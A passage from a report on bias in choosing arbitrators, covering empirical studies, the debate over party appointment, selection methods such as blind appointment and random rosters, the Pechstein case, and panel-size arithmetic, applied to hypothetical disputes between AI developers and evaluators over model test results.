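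Puig and Strezhnev call this the "David effect", after the biblical underdog. They explain it as a combination of people's dislike of unequal burdens and their preference for helping those who seem to deserve it. A poor state that wins has spent money defending itself against a claim that should never have been brought, so arbitrators want to compensate it, but they don't have the same sympathy for a poor state that loses.

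The effect is about as large as the affiliation effect, given the uncertainty in both. So an arbitrator's loyalty and sympathy may sometimes favour different parties, for example when a large company appoints an arbitrator in a case that a much smaller opponent wins. Hiding who made the appointment would then remove only the loyalty.

### Evidence from real cases

Researchers who study real cases cannot isolate the effect of affiliation, but they can ask whether the choice of arbitrator helps a party win. Lawyers think it does. Traxler (2024), in *Pro-claimant bias in arbitrator selection*, interviewed 48 practitioners of investment arbitration, one of whom wanted an appointee with "the legal intellect to convince the president of the tribunal". A party's lawyers normally guide the choice, so choosing well may be part of what good lawyers provide. Franck and Wylie, in *Predicting Outcomes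 in Investment Treaty Arbitration*, analysed 159 completed cases and found that parties with more experienced lawyers did better. But The Practice's *How Counsel Shape Arbitral Outcomes* (2026) says that surprisingly little research has examined how lawyers influence outcomes.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from sport. In *Can't buy me arbitrator love?* (*Arbitration International*, 2025), Lindholm studied the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals against the decisions of sports bodies, such as doping bans. Each side picks an arbitrator from an official list, and the court names the president of the panel. The court is unusually easy to study because it either overturns or upholds a decision, which shows who won, and because the list shows whom each party could have chosen but didn't.

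Lindholm collected 1,471 awards from 1986 to 2022, probably a little more than half of those the court issued in such cases. He first looked at experience. Of the 688 people who have ever been on the list, 24 received half of all appointments. Appellants who chose one of these frequent appointees, whom Lindholm calls "super-arbitrators", won 55 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for those who chose someone else. Appellants with a super-arbitrator won 59 per cent of the time when the other side did not choose one too, and 51 per cent, the average for all cases, when it did.

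Lindholm puts the advantage at about 30 per cent after adjusting for the type of case, the year and whether a sports body brought the appeal. This probably refers to the odds of winning, since odds of 55 to 45 are about a third better than odds of 48 to 52. It does not mean that a party's chance of winning rises by 30 percentage points.

He then measured each available arbitrator's leanings by how often their earlier panels had taken a hard line on discipline and how often they had ruled for sports governing bodies. Parties were more likely to win when their appointee's record matched their interests. International governing bodies, such as FIFA and the World Anti-Doping Agency, were better than other parties at finding such arbitrators. Lindholm suggests this is because parties who appear often have seen more arbitrators at work. Hiring more lawyers, or more experienced ones, helped athletes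 and clubs partly make up for the governing bodies' advantage in appointing super-arbitrators, but it did not help them find arbitrators who shared their outlook.

These are correlations, and stronger cases could explain some of them. If governing bodies bring strong appeals and keep appointing the same people, those people will build up a record of ruling for governing bodies even if they have no leaning. Lindholm's adjustments can remove only part of this problem, and he says the study neither supports nor rules out an affiliation effect. It does show that a party can gain an advantage by appointing someone who honestly agrees with it, even if that person would not favour a party for appointing them.

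Frequent users have the same advantage in disputes between American consumers and their brokers, where each side can strike names from a list of possible arbitrators. An early version of *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* reports that the average firm had taken part in 81 cases, and that firms keep internal rankings of arbitrators and lists of names to strike. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018) conclude that giving the parties more choice helps well-informed consumers and hurts the rest. They also argue that the harm spreads beyond individual picks, because arbitrators want to be chosen. If firms choose more knowledgeably than consumers, every arbitrator has a reason to favour firms more.

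### The argument over abolishing party appointment

Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, started the current debate in 2010 by calling party appointment a "moral hazard". In economics, the term describes people who take risks or behave badly because someone else bears the consequences. An arbitrator who helps the party that appointed them harms the other party and weakens confidence in arbitration. Paulsson proposed that the parties choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body, preferably from an existing list of qualified people.

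*Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (Rogers, 2023) includes several bad examples of party-appointed arbitrators. When the United States and Britain arbitrated the Alaskan boundary, one of the American appointees was the serving Secretary of War, and President Theodore Roosevelt privately wrote to the American members about the result he wanted. In the Loewen case, the United States defeated a claim by Canadian investors under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The American appointee later recalled that Justice Department officials had met him before he accepted the job and told him that if the country lost, "we could lose NAFTA".

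These stories show what can go wrong but not how often. Secret instructions are also a different problem from an honest tendency to favour one side, and the rules already prohibit them. The experiment is better evidence for Paulsson's claim because it found a bias in ordinary arbitrators who were under no pressure. Lindholm's findings support Paulsson's remedy more than his diagnosis. An arbitrator who would have voted the same way without the appointment is not a case of moral hazard, but taking the choice away from the parties would still remove the advantage they gain from choosing.

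Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, reject Paulsson's view that party appointees are untrustworthy. They argue that no sensible party would appoint an obviously biased arbitrator, because that arbitrator would lose influence over the other two members and one guaranteed vote out of three is worth little. They add that most tribunals with party appointees decide unanimously. When an appointee does dissent in favour of the appointing party, they attribute it to a "shared outlook" that the party's lawyers found through good research.

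The argument about influence is reasonable for notorious partisans, but the sports data suggest that it fails for people with milder leanings. Parties did better with an appointee whose record suited them, so these appointees seem to have kept enough credibility to be useful. The "shared outlook" is another name for the selection effect. Brower and Rosenberg regard it as harmless because the arbitrator acts in good faith. That may be true of the arbitrator's conduct, but it does not make the result fair to an opponent who lacked the knowledge to find an equally sympathetic person.

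Their main defence is that parties trust a tribunal more if they helped to choose it, and so accept defeat more willingly. They also worry that an official list would favour candidates with good political connections. They trace party appointment back to the Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Britain. Surveys confirm that users like it. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 79 per cent of respondents thought it gave parties more confidence in the process and 66 per cent wanted to keep it. Only 7 per cent had a lot of confidence that arbitral institutions could make good appointments.

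Confidence is separate from acceptance of the result. In another survey, from 2008, 84 per cent of respondents reported that their opponents had fully complied in more than 76 per cent of cases. Without a comparison to tribunals chosen in other ways, this high rate of compliance cannot show that party appointment was the reason. Some states have also been willing to give up party appointment. The Netherlands removed it from its model investment treaty in 2019, and the European Union wants to replace party appointees in investment cases with permanent members of a court.

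Rogers argues that every decision-maker has biases, so both sides should instead ask which biases a tribunal should accept. She recommends treating the party appointee as a devil's advocate, who makes sure that the tribunal takes one side's case seriously and challenges the other arbitrators when they agree too easily. The appointee also brings a perspective that the tribunal might otherwise lack and balances the other side's choice. The duty of impartiality would then prohibit particular kinds of misconduct but allow an appointee to be sympathetic.

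She also regards most of the empirical claims about party appointees as deeply flawed. This criticism is strong against anyone who infers loyalty from awards or dissents, because parties could produce the same pattern by choosing arbitrators who already agree with them. It is weaker against the randomised experiment, though that experiment differs greatly from a real tribunal. Although some bias is inevitable, not all of it is acceptable. Every judge has opinions about how to read a treaty, and an arbitrator can defend such an opinion with reasons. But no legal argument could justify an arbitrator dividing the costs differently because the other party had appointed them.

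Lindholm's figures give some support to the idea that the two sides' appointees cancel each other out. When both sides appointed a super-arbitrator, the appellant's success rate returned to the average. But this protects the parties only if they choose equally well, and the governing bodies chose better than the athletes. Lindholm therefore wants the sports court to abolish party appointment and assign cases at random to arbitrators who serve fixed terms.

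Even if the biases of the two party-appointed members balanced perfectly, the panel would lose the benefit of three independent votes. If each of three independent members has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, a majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time. If two of the members always vote for opposite sides, the chair decides every case alone, and the panel is right only 70 per cent of the time. A good devil's advocate might make up the difference by improving the chair's reasoning. None of the studies tests this, partly because investment disputes rarely have an independently known right answer to compare with the ruling.

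In *Who Decides Who Decides in International Investment Arbitration?*, Giorgetti proposes a compromise that would keep party appointment, make it easier to challenge biased arbitrators and enlarge the pool of candidates. Easier challenges would help with misconduct and undisclosed ties, but would do little about affiliation, which cannot be detected in any one case, or about selection, since a general leaning is not normally grounds for removal. A larger pool could reduce the influence of a small elite, but it would also give well-informed parties more people to choose from.

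### What carries over to AI disputes

No study has tested these effects on a panel that decides disputes about AI models. Such a panel would include technical experts as well as lawyers, and evidence from forensic assessment suggests that experts can take sides too. In a 2013 experiment, which Puig and Strezhnev cite, Murrie and colleagues paid more than a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. On average, those who believed they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was smaller on the rating scale that left less room for judgement.

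The same few developers would appear before the panel repeatedly. Six companies signed the White House accord, and a large share of disputes over the most capable models would probably involve one of them. These companies would learn how each member thinks, as international governing bodies have done in sport. This would tend to strengthen the selection effect, which is a reason to limit the parties' choice of members. The affiliation effect could also be stronger, because members who want to sit again would have few potential appointers to please.

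The developer's advantage would depend on its opponent. METR or UK AISI might appear before the panel almost as often as a developer and learn just as much about its members, whereas a university group with its first finding would know less than the developer, like an athlete facing FIFA. Nobody would have past rulings to study in the panel's first year or two, but candidates' publications, former employers and funders are often public. In such a small field, a developer would not need many rulings to work out who was likely to agree with it.

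Sympathy for the weaker party would sometimes help the evaluator, which may be a nonprofit facing one of the world's richest companies. The David effect appeared when arbitrators divided costs, and it mostly benefited a party that had already won. There is therefore little reason to expect it to change who wins, but it could well affect who pays for a new test.

Many disputed questions about AI can be tested again, though, which leaves less room for favouritism. Puig and Strezhnev deliberately chose a question that arbitrators could answer as they liked. If the panel in the worked case orders a neutral tester to rerun the 100 cyber tasks under agreed conditions, a member's loyalty cannot change how many the model solves. Later tests of the same version of the model could also show which members had judged well, a check that investment arbitrators seldom face.

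Retesting helps less when the members must agree on the test conditions. In the worked case, they would have to decide how much elicitation to allow, and a member who leans towards the developer can sincerely argue for fewer attempts and weaker tools. Party appointment is therefore riskier when members are deciding what a threshold means or what counts as a fair test than when they are reading the score afterwards.

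The people most at risk from a wrong ruling would have no say in choosing the panel. If the panel wrongly finds that a model is below a threshold, the harm may fall on hospitals that had no part in the case but suffer a cyberattack. This is a strong reason not to let the parties appoint the arbitrators. Rogers complains that defenders of party appointment care too much about what the parties think of a tribunal and too little about everyone else, and her complaint applies even more strongly to these disputes.

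The public also could not rely on the two appointees to balance each other. Their leanings cancel out only where the developer and the evaluator disagree. If both parties would rather avoid a public fight, for example over an embarrassing report, their appointees may lean the same way.

The strongest argument for party appointment in AI disputes is that a developer may refuse to sign a contract that lets arbitrators rule on its release date unless it has a say in choosing them. States have long demanded the same say when agreeing to arbitrate. A legislature can require arbitration without the developer's agreement, so it has much less reason to let the developer appoint a member of the panel.

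## Choosing the panel members

A panel's designer can give the parties full control over who sits on it, limit that control, or remove it. The six methods below are ordered roughly from most party control to least. Some reduce the affiliation effect but leave the selection effect in place.

| Method | Who acts, in order | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open party appointment | Each side names a member, then the two members agree on a chair | Neither | Affiliation and selection |
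| Blind party appointment | Each side gives a name to an administrator, who appoints both people without telling them who chose them | Affiliation | Selection |
| Striking and ranking | An administrator sends both sides the same list; each strikes some names and ranks the others; the administrator adds up the rankings | Affiliation, and selection if both sides know the candidates equally well | The advantage of the better-informed side |
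| Appointing authority | An outside person or institution picks the members, sometimes after consulting the parties | Affiliation and selection by the parties | The authority's own leanings |
| Random draw from a roster | Someone compiles the roster in advance; an administrator removes people with conflicts and draws lots | Affiliation and selection by the parties | The leanings of whoever compiled the roster, and luck |
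| Standing body | Governments or other electors choose members for fixed terms; the body assigns them to cases | Affiliation and selection by the parties | The electors' leanings, for as long as the terms last |

### Open appointment and the claimant's head start

Open appointment lets each side pick one panel member, but in investor-state disputes the investor has more time to choose. It decides when to file its claim, so its lawyers can study possible arbitrators for months beforehand. The state may have to hire a law firm before it can choose anyone, and Traxler found in his interviews that states often cannot do both before the deadline.

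According to Traxler, states that are short of time tend to make one of four mistakes. They appoint a famous jurist with little experience of investment cases, a famous arbitrator who usually favours investors, or a famous arbitrator whose public positions are so firm that colleagues will discount that arbitrator's views. Or they appoint nobody, so the appointing authority fills their seat while the investor still chooses its own arbitrator.

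Well-prepared lawyers, by contrast, first identify the issues likely to decide the case, according to the book excerpt published by The Practice. They then draw up a shortlist from their firm's internal rosters, check each candidate's record, and try to predict how much each would influence the other two arbitrators. The state ought to have an advantage, because it usually picks second and knows whom the investor chose. If states still choose badly, preparation probably matters more than the order of picks. But the evidence consists of practitioners' impressions, so it cannot show how often states make each mistake or how many cases they lose as a result.

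In an AI dispute, the side that files would have the same head start, but a large developer would often be better prepared whoever filed. Longer deadlines would help the evaluator, but in the worked case the release is six weeks away. The administrator could instead publish a file on each eligible person, listing their past rulings, publications, employers and funders. This would narrow the information gap, but it would also make it easier for both sides to find someone sympathetic.

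### Blind appointment

Under blind appointment, each party still picks a member, but the parties and the administrator do not tell the members who picked whom. The parties also have to give up private interviews with candidates, because an interview would reveal which party was interested. The CPR Institute, an arbitration body in New York, offers a "screened" procedure of this kind.

In *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016), Puig considers blinding more promising than the alternatives because it reduces bias and still lets the parties help form the tribunal. He accepts that it has limits and practical problems. A reader commenting on his post for Wolters Kluwer raised one of them. Parties pick arbitrators whose known views suit their case, so an arbitrator who has read the arguments can probably tell which party picked her.

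Hiding from panel members which side chose them is less effective the more often they guess correctly. Suppose members favour whichever side they believe chose them, and guess correctly 80 per cent of the time. They will favour the side that chose them in 80 per cent of cases and the other side in 20 per cent. The average tilt towards the real appointer is then 80 − 20 = 60 per cent of what it would be under open appointment, so blinding removes only 40 per cent of the affiliation effect. If members can only guess at random, the average tilt disappears.

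In AI disputes, panel members could often guess which side had chosen them, even if nobody told them. A member who once worked for an evaluator and has criticised developers' tests, for example, would easily guess that the evaluator had picked her. The administrator could make guessing harder by filling some seats by lot and not telling members which ones, so that a member could not be sure that either side had chosen her.

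Even perfect secrecy would not change the selection effect. Rogers notes that parties generally avoid blind procedures, just as they avoid letting an institution choose for them.

### Striking and ranking names

Striking and ranking lets the parties veto candidates but not pick one outright. Investment lawyers already use it to choose chairs. Because either side can veto a candidate, neither is likely to get a chair who shares its views, so lawyers often look for someone who will work better with their own appointee than with the other side's.

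Suppose the parties in the worked case use this method to choose a chair from nine people, A to I. A, B and C lean towards developers; D, E and F are in between; and G, H and I lean towards evaluators. Each side strikes three names and ranks the other six from 1 (best) to 6, without seeing the other side's choices. The person with the lowest total gets the seat.

If each side strikes three names from a list of nine, at least three people remain. Four remain if both sides strike one of the same people. With *n* names and *s* strikes per side, as few as *n* − 2*s* people may remain, so the administrator should check that everyone on the list is available and free of conflicts before sending it out.

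Here the developer strikes G, H and I, and the evaluator strikes A, B and C. The developer's honest order is A, B, C, D, E, F, and the evaluator's is G, H, I, E, F, D. Only the ranks of D, E and F now count:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's honest rank | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Evaluator's honest rank | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** | **11** |
| Developer's tactical rank | 1 | 6 | 5 |
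| Evaluator's honest rank | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **10** | **10** |

If both sides rank honestly, E becomes chair. But the developer can predict that the evaluator will strike A, B and C, so it loses nothing by moving them down its list. It ranks D first and puts E, D's strongest rival, last. D then wins easily, although the evaluator likes D least of the three. The evaluator could respond with the same tactic. If it moved E to the top of its own list, D and E would tie at 7.

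The administrator can weaken this tactic by renumbering the ranks after the strikes, so that each side's list runs from 1 to 3. Honest rankings still give the seat to E, with a total of 3 against 4 for D and 5 for F. If the developer now ranks E last, all three tie at 4 and the administrator draws lots. The developer then has a one in three chance of getting D, but the same chance of getting F, its last choice. The tactic is therefore worth trying only if the developer prefers D to E by more than it prefers E to F.

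A bigger weakness is that the method favors the side that knows more about the candidates. An evaluator that knew nothing about the nine candidates and struck three at random would have only a 1 in 84 chance of removing all of A, B and C. On average, two of the three would remain, and the developer could rank them first and second.

Something similar happens to American consumers in disputes with their brokers. Egan and colleagues studied about 5,000 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator, FINRA, generates each list of possible arbitrators at random and the parties strike names from it, so a consistent tilt in who is selected must come largely from the parties' choices. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 per cent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides were equally well informed, their strikes would cancel out. An arbitrator one standard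 deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 in a median case.

The firms' advantage was smaller when the consumer's lawyer specialised in arbitration. Earlier studies of disputes between unions and employers, who both know the arbitrators well, found little difference among the arbitrators chosen. Strike-and-rank might therefore work well between a large developer and METR but badly when the evaluator is a newcomer. Extra strikes would increase the developer's advantage over a newcomer, as they increase firms' advantage over uninformed consumers in Egan and colleagues' model.

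Vetoes can also distort rulings, even when both sides have the same information. Klement and Neeman analyse this problem in *Does Information About Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* An arbitrator who wants more work must avoid looking biased to either side, so she may be tempted to rule wrongly when the right ruling would make her record look lopsided. For example, a panel member who had correctly ruled against developers in three cases might be tempted to find for the developer in the fourth. Publishing members' records would help the less-informed side but strengthen this temptation.

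### Appointing authorities and draws by lot

An appointing authority can choose the whole panel in place of the parties, or fill a seat when they cannot agree. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm appoints arbitrators without a roster. According to the *SCC report on arbitrator appointments in SCC cases 2020–2024*, people who want to sit can enter their details in a registry, the institute's secretariat proposes candidates and its board appoints them. An appointing authority can look for the skills a case needs, such as experience in designing cyber tests.

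The authority's influence also extends beyond the seats it fills. *Appointing Authorities and the Selection of Arbitrators in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (2019) considers how the authority affects the parties' own choices and the overall pool of arbitrators. For instance, a party that expects the authority to name a cautious chair may look for an appointee who gets on with cautious people. Arbitrators who want work also have a reason to please the authority. Trying to please the authority does less harm than trying to please a party, as long as the authority has no stake in the disputes.

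When arbitrators are drawn at random, nobody chooses who hears a particular case. Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from the parties would raise the average consumer's award by about $60,000, or 8 per cent of the amount requested. About 60 per cent of the gain would come from ending the firms' advantage in striking names. The rest would come from arbitrators behaving differently once they no longer competed to seem friendly to the industry. These figures come from a model fitted to past cases, since FINRA has not tried the change.

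Choosing panel members at random can produce a lopsided panel. Suppose a roster of 30 people contains ten who lean towards developers, ten who lean towards evaluators and ten who lean neither way. If an administrator draws three at random, there is a 25 per cent chance that at least two lean towards developers and an equal chance that at least two lean towards evaluators. So about half of all panels would have a majority that leans towards one side, even though the roster is balanced.

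The administrator could avoid a one-sided panel by drawing one member from each of three groups: people who have worked for developers, people who have worked for evaluators, and people who have done neither, who would supply the chair. Nobody can reliably label people by their leanings, but work history is a reasonable substitute that outsiders can check. It is crude, because some former employees are a developer's harshest critics, yet it would still rule out a panel made up entirely of one side's former staff.

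### Permanent members: the investment courts

CETA, the European Union's trade agreement with Canada, provides for a permanent tribunal to hear investors' claims. It would have 15 members: five from the EU, five from Canada and five from other countries. A joint committee of the EU and Canada would appoint them. Three members, one from each group, would hear each case, and the member from a third country would preside. The tribunal's president must rotate assignments so that the parties cannot predict who will hear a case.

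The EU has put similar courts into agreements with Singapore and Vietnam, but none of them appears to have heard a case. The law firm Aceris Law notes that CETA's court provisions are not in force because ratification is incomplete. It also objects that governments, which are nearly always the defendants, choose all the members, while investors have no equivalent role. One reply is that Canada and the EU also want to protect their own investors abroad, so each has a reason to appoint people who will treat investors fairly. That reply is weaker when one country's companies seldom invest in the other.

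UNCITRAL's Working Group III has been holding a wider negotiation since 2017. CCSI's *Time, Form and Coalitions* lists two early results, a code of conduct for arbitrators and a statute for a centre that will advise developing countries. The permanent court is taking longer. According to UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent appellate tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025), the group agreed in September 2025 to write separate statutes for a first-instance tribunal and an appellate one.

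Delegates discussed both drafts in Vienna in March 2026. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* reports that they were still debating basic matters, such as whether the court should also hear disputes between states. They gave some parts of the statutes only a first reading, according to ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform*, and plan to finish in 2027. States would then have to decide whether to join.

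A national legislature could create a permanent bench in a year or two, whereas an international one might require a ten-year wait for a treaty, which is too long for an AI panel. Permanent members would learn the technical material and would not depend on the parties for their next case, although they can come to depend on whoever controls their salaries and the renewal of their terms. A bad set of appointments would also affect every case until the terms end. A permanent bench needs steady work, and nobody knows yet whether AI disputes would provide it.

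### The Court of Arbitration for Sport and the Pechstein case

The Court of Arbitration for Sport is the most useful test case for a closed roster, because many of its cases depend on a laboratory finding that the athlete disputes.

Sports bodies originally controlled the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The International Olympic Committee created the court in 1984 and paid its expenses. The committee, its president, the international federations and the national Olympic committees each appointed a quarter of the court's 60 members. In 1993, Swiss judges questioned the court's independence from the International Olympic Committee, and the following year a new governing council took over the court and its roster.

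But the same organisations still had most of the influence over the council. According to a later European judgment published by lagen.nu, the rules in 2009 let sports bodies appoint 12 of the council's 20 members. Those 12 appointed four more to protect athletes' interests, and the 16 together appointed the last four, who were meant to be independent. So the sports bodies also controlled, through their appointees, who got the other eight seats. Three-fifths of the arbitrators on the roster also came from names the sports bodies had proposed.

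Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater and five-time Olympic champion, challenged a doping ban under that system. No test had found a banned substance. Dispute Resolution Germany explains that the International Skating Union based the ban on irregular levels of reticulocytes, or young red blood cells, in her samples from the 2009 world championships. The Union inferred that she had manipulated her blood and banned her for two years. She appealed to the sports court, which ruled against her in November 2009.

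Pechstein then spent more than fifteen years in litigation, partly over whether the court was independent. Judges disagreed about the roster:

- In Oberlandesgericht München (2015), the Munich appeal court found that the Union had abused its market power by forcing an athlete to accept an imbalanced tribunal.
- Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2016. As CMS Law-Now's *German landmark decision on sports arbitration before CAS* (2016) reports, it saw no structural imbalance, because athletes and sports bodies share an interest in fighting doping.
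- In the European Court of Human Rights' *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), a majority found the sports court independent enough, but also found that it had violated Pechstein's rights by refusing her a public hearing.

The German court's argument about shared interests is unconvincing. An athlete may want clean sport and still want to win her own doping case. Similarly, the developer and the evaluator in the worked case may both want safe models, but one needs the panel to accept 44 and the other needs it to accept 57.

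The European majority relied on Pechstein's failure to show that any particular person on the roster of about 300 was biased (Strasbourg Observers, 2018). This sets a very high bar, since no athlete could investigate 300 people. An imbalance in who writes a list can also matter even if each person on it is honest. Two judges dissented because they thought the sports bodies had too much influence over the choice of arbitrators. The ruling is better read as a legal minimum than as a recommendation for new institutions.

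In 2022, Germany's highest court revived Pechstein's claim for damages. According to the press release *Constitutional complaint challenging admissibility of arbitration clause successful* (2022), the court's main objection was again the lack of a right to a public hearing. The court added that when one party can dictate a contract, the law must protect the other party's basic rights. An evaluator that must accept a developer's arbitration clause to get access to a model is in a similar position, so a roster controlled by the developer might not survive a challenge in court.

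The laboratory finding came into doubt much later. After a hearing in Munich in October 2024, Pechstein and her father took specialised blood tests at a Swiss hospital. According to ISU (2025), the tests showed that she has a mild form of an inherited blood disorder that makes red cells break down early, which can raise the number of young ones. The two sides settled her claim, which Bluewin's *Claudia Pechstein ends her illustrious career at the age of 53* (2025) puts at about €8.4 million. The Union did not concede that the ban was wrong, but at least part of the evidence now had an innocent explanation. A fairer roster might not have led to a different ruling in 2009, but the case shows that parties can argue for years about who sits on a panel while hardly examining the disputed measurement.

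In 2012 the sports court dropped the fixed shares for its roster, and athletes' commissions can now propose names too. In its *Statement on the decision made by the ECHR* (2018), the court said that most council members now come from outside sports organisations. But the sports bodies have kept their power to appoint. Practical Law's *Arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2024) reports that the council grew from 20 to 22 members in 2022, and the international federations appoint the two new ones.

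A closed roster also does little to reduce the selection effect if the parties can still pick from it. In the sports awards discussed earlier, international governing bodies won 83 per cent of the appeals they brought, compared with 47 per cent for other appellants. The governing bodies may have won more often largely because their appeals were stronger, but their advantage shrank when the analysis adjusted for how well each side's appointee matched its interests.

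### Who could control an AI roster

The obvious candidates to compile a roster for AI disputes all have a stake in them. Developers could pay for it and know most of the experts, but they would repeat the mistake that sports bodies made. Evaluators are the other party to these disputes, and the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would have its own standards to defend.

A government would have more legitimacy, but governments are also evaluators. If the US Commerce Department kept the list of panel candidates, it would choose who judges the test results of its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new administration could also replace people whose rulings it disliked, and a foreign evaluator such as UK AISI would have reason to distrust a list that Washington controlled. An international institution can have the same problem. By custom, the United States chooses the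 president of the World Bank, who fills empty seats on ICSID tribunals.

A mixed council is probably the best option, if its seats are distributed so that no group can control it. Suppose it has nine members and adds names to the roster or removes them by a simple majority of five. Developers appoint two members, evaluators two, and governments of different countries two. Outside organisations appoint the other three. These might be national science academies, an association of judges, and a body representing hospitals or other likely victims of a cyberattack. Any two of the interested groups have only four votes, so adding a name requires support from at least one outside member or from all three interested groups.

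The outside organisations must choose their own representatives. In the sports court, the dominant group helped choose the members who were supposed to balance it, which made their independence hard to trust. The council should also refuse outside members who have recently worked for a developer or an evaluator, just as Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for auditors who move between the two sides. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because many academics depend on developers for research funding or computing power.

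Impartiality depends on how panel members are chosen from the roster as well as on who controls it. In the sports court, an official appointed by the council chooses the president of each appeal panel, so the council could influence cases even if the roster were balanced. An AI panel should draw members by lot, from groups based on work history, and publish the method so that anyone can check the draw. The council should change the roster only on fixed dates. Otherwise a group that expected a dispute could add a sympathetic member shortly before it began.

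The draw would take a day, which suits a case with six weeks until release. If developers refuse to join without some say in the selection, the administrator could draw three names for each seat and let each side strike one, leaving at least one person for every seat. A side that knew more about the candidates could gain little from a single strike.

Setting up the council would take time, so the first contracts between developers and evaluators could name an existing institution to keep a temporary list. The Permanent Court of Arbitration is a reasonable choice. It has no stake in AI testing, and it already keeps specialised lists of arbitrators and scientific experts for disputes about the environment and outer space.

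## Setting the panel's size, chair and mix of expertise

Drawing names by lot stops either side from picking its own judges, but a designer must still decide how many people to draw, who should lead them and what they should know. Investment tribunals usually have three members, most of them lawyers. A panel for AI disputes would probably do better with five members, a minority of them lawyers.

### How size changes accuracy

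Suppose that each neutral member has a 75 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, and that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. On a panel of three, all three are right with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also about 0.42, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general rule in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right.

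If opposed partisans take two of the three seats, the chair decides alone and accuracy falls to 75 per cent. Adding two more neutral members brings it back to 84 per cent. One of the partisans always votes for the right answer, so the panel of five decides correctly whenever at least two of its three neutral members do.

| Panel | Majority is right | Chair's vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| Three neutral members | 84% | 38% of cases |
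| Two opposed partisans and a neutral chair | 75% | Every case |
| Two opposed partisans and three neutral members | 84% | 38% of cases |
| Five neutral members | 90% | 21% of cases |

The last column shows the chance that the other members split evenly. On a neutral panel of three, this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5 per cent. Going from five neutral members to seven would raise accuracy only to 93 per cent, which is probably not worth paying two more people and working around their schedules when a release is six weeks away.

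Partisans do more harm when no partisan on the other side offsets their votes. A panel of one partisan and two neutral members is right 94 per cent of the time when the partisan's side deserves to win and 56 per cent when it does not. With two partisans on the same side and three neutral members, the figures are 98 and 42 per cent. A panel risks having partisans on only one side when the developer and the evaluator both want to avoid a public fight.

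### When members make the same mistakes

Real panel members are not independent. They may have read the same papers, worked in the same laboratories and picked up the same belief about, say, how many attempts a fair test should allow. Suppose that in half of all cases every member relies on a shared belief that is right 75 per cent of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. A neutral panel of three is then right in about 80 per cent of cases (halfway between 75 per cent with the shared belief and 84 per cent with independent judgement), and a panel of five in about 82 per cent. Even a panel of thousands could not do better than 87.5 per cent, which is less than five independent members achieve.

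If two of the three members share the belief and the third is an equally able outsider, the panel is still right only 80 per cent of the time, because the two outvote the outsider whenever the belief is wrong. On a panel of five where only two members share it, accuracy rises to 87 per cent. So people with the same training and sources should hold fewer than half the votes. This calculation leaves out discussion, in which an outsider who spots the mistake might well persuade the others.

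### The chair's influence

The chair of a three-member panel has more influence than either of the other members. *Influence in investor-state dispute settlement* (Cahill-O'Callaghan, Howard and Brekoulakis, 2023) draws on 96 interviews with arbitrators, lawyers and officials of arbitral institutions. It describes how the chair manages the case, usually writes the first draft of the award and has the decisive vote if the other two disagree. Some rules let the chair make the award alone when there is no majority, although the paper reports that this has never happened in an investment case.

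The other members can still be influential. Lawyers who appoint arbitrators told the interviewers they looked for someone with enough "clout" to persuade the tribunal, but people who had sat on tribunals put more weight on knowing the case file. Members affect the result when they are prepared well enough to answer the chair's questions or have expertise the others lack.

Some statistical evidence suggests that the choice of chair affects who wins. *Winning or Losing in Investor-to-State Dispute Resolution* (Donaubauer, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp, 2017) used a United Nations database of 739 investment cases, of which 471 had ended. It scored each arbitrator by subtracting the number of earlier appointments by states from the number by investors. When the chair's score was one standard deviation higher, the investor's chance of winning rose by 8.1 percentage points, from an average of 39 per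 cent. The result held under several checks, including different ways of counting settled and discontinued cases. The chair's score mattered less when the state had appointed an experienced arbitrator, which fits what the interviewees said about preparation.

Donaubauer and colleagues' "bias" score records who appointed the chair in earlier cases, not how the chair voted. It could predict the outcome for a reason other than partiality, although they see none. Both sides normally have to accept the chair, so a state that agreed to someone investors often appoint may also have had weaker lawyers, who would have lost more cases under any chair. The finding is still suggestive, and their remedy of choosing chairs who have not served one side much more than the other is easy to adopt.

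That remedy may result in less experienced chairs. About a third of the chairs in the database had never been appointed by either side, and they had chaired an average of 1.7 cases each, compared with 7.1 for chairs whom both sides had appointed at some point.

*Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) examines who becomes chair, using data on 472 arbitrators and their 4,472 appearances as arbitrators, lawyers or expert witnesses. Arbitrators who had dissented were 17 percentage points less likely to serve as chair in each later appearance. Those with government experience were 11 points more likely to chair, and those living in a country one step higher on the World Bank's four-step income scale were 13 points more likely. These are correlations, but they suggest that chairs tend to be agreeable people who have worked in government and live in rich countries. Such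 people may be good at finding a compromise but less good at noticing a mistake that everyone present has made.

### A small and connected pool

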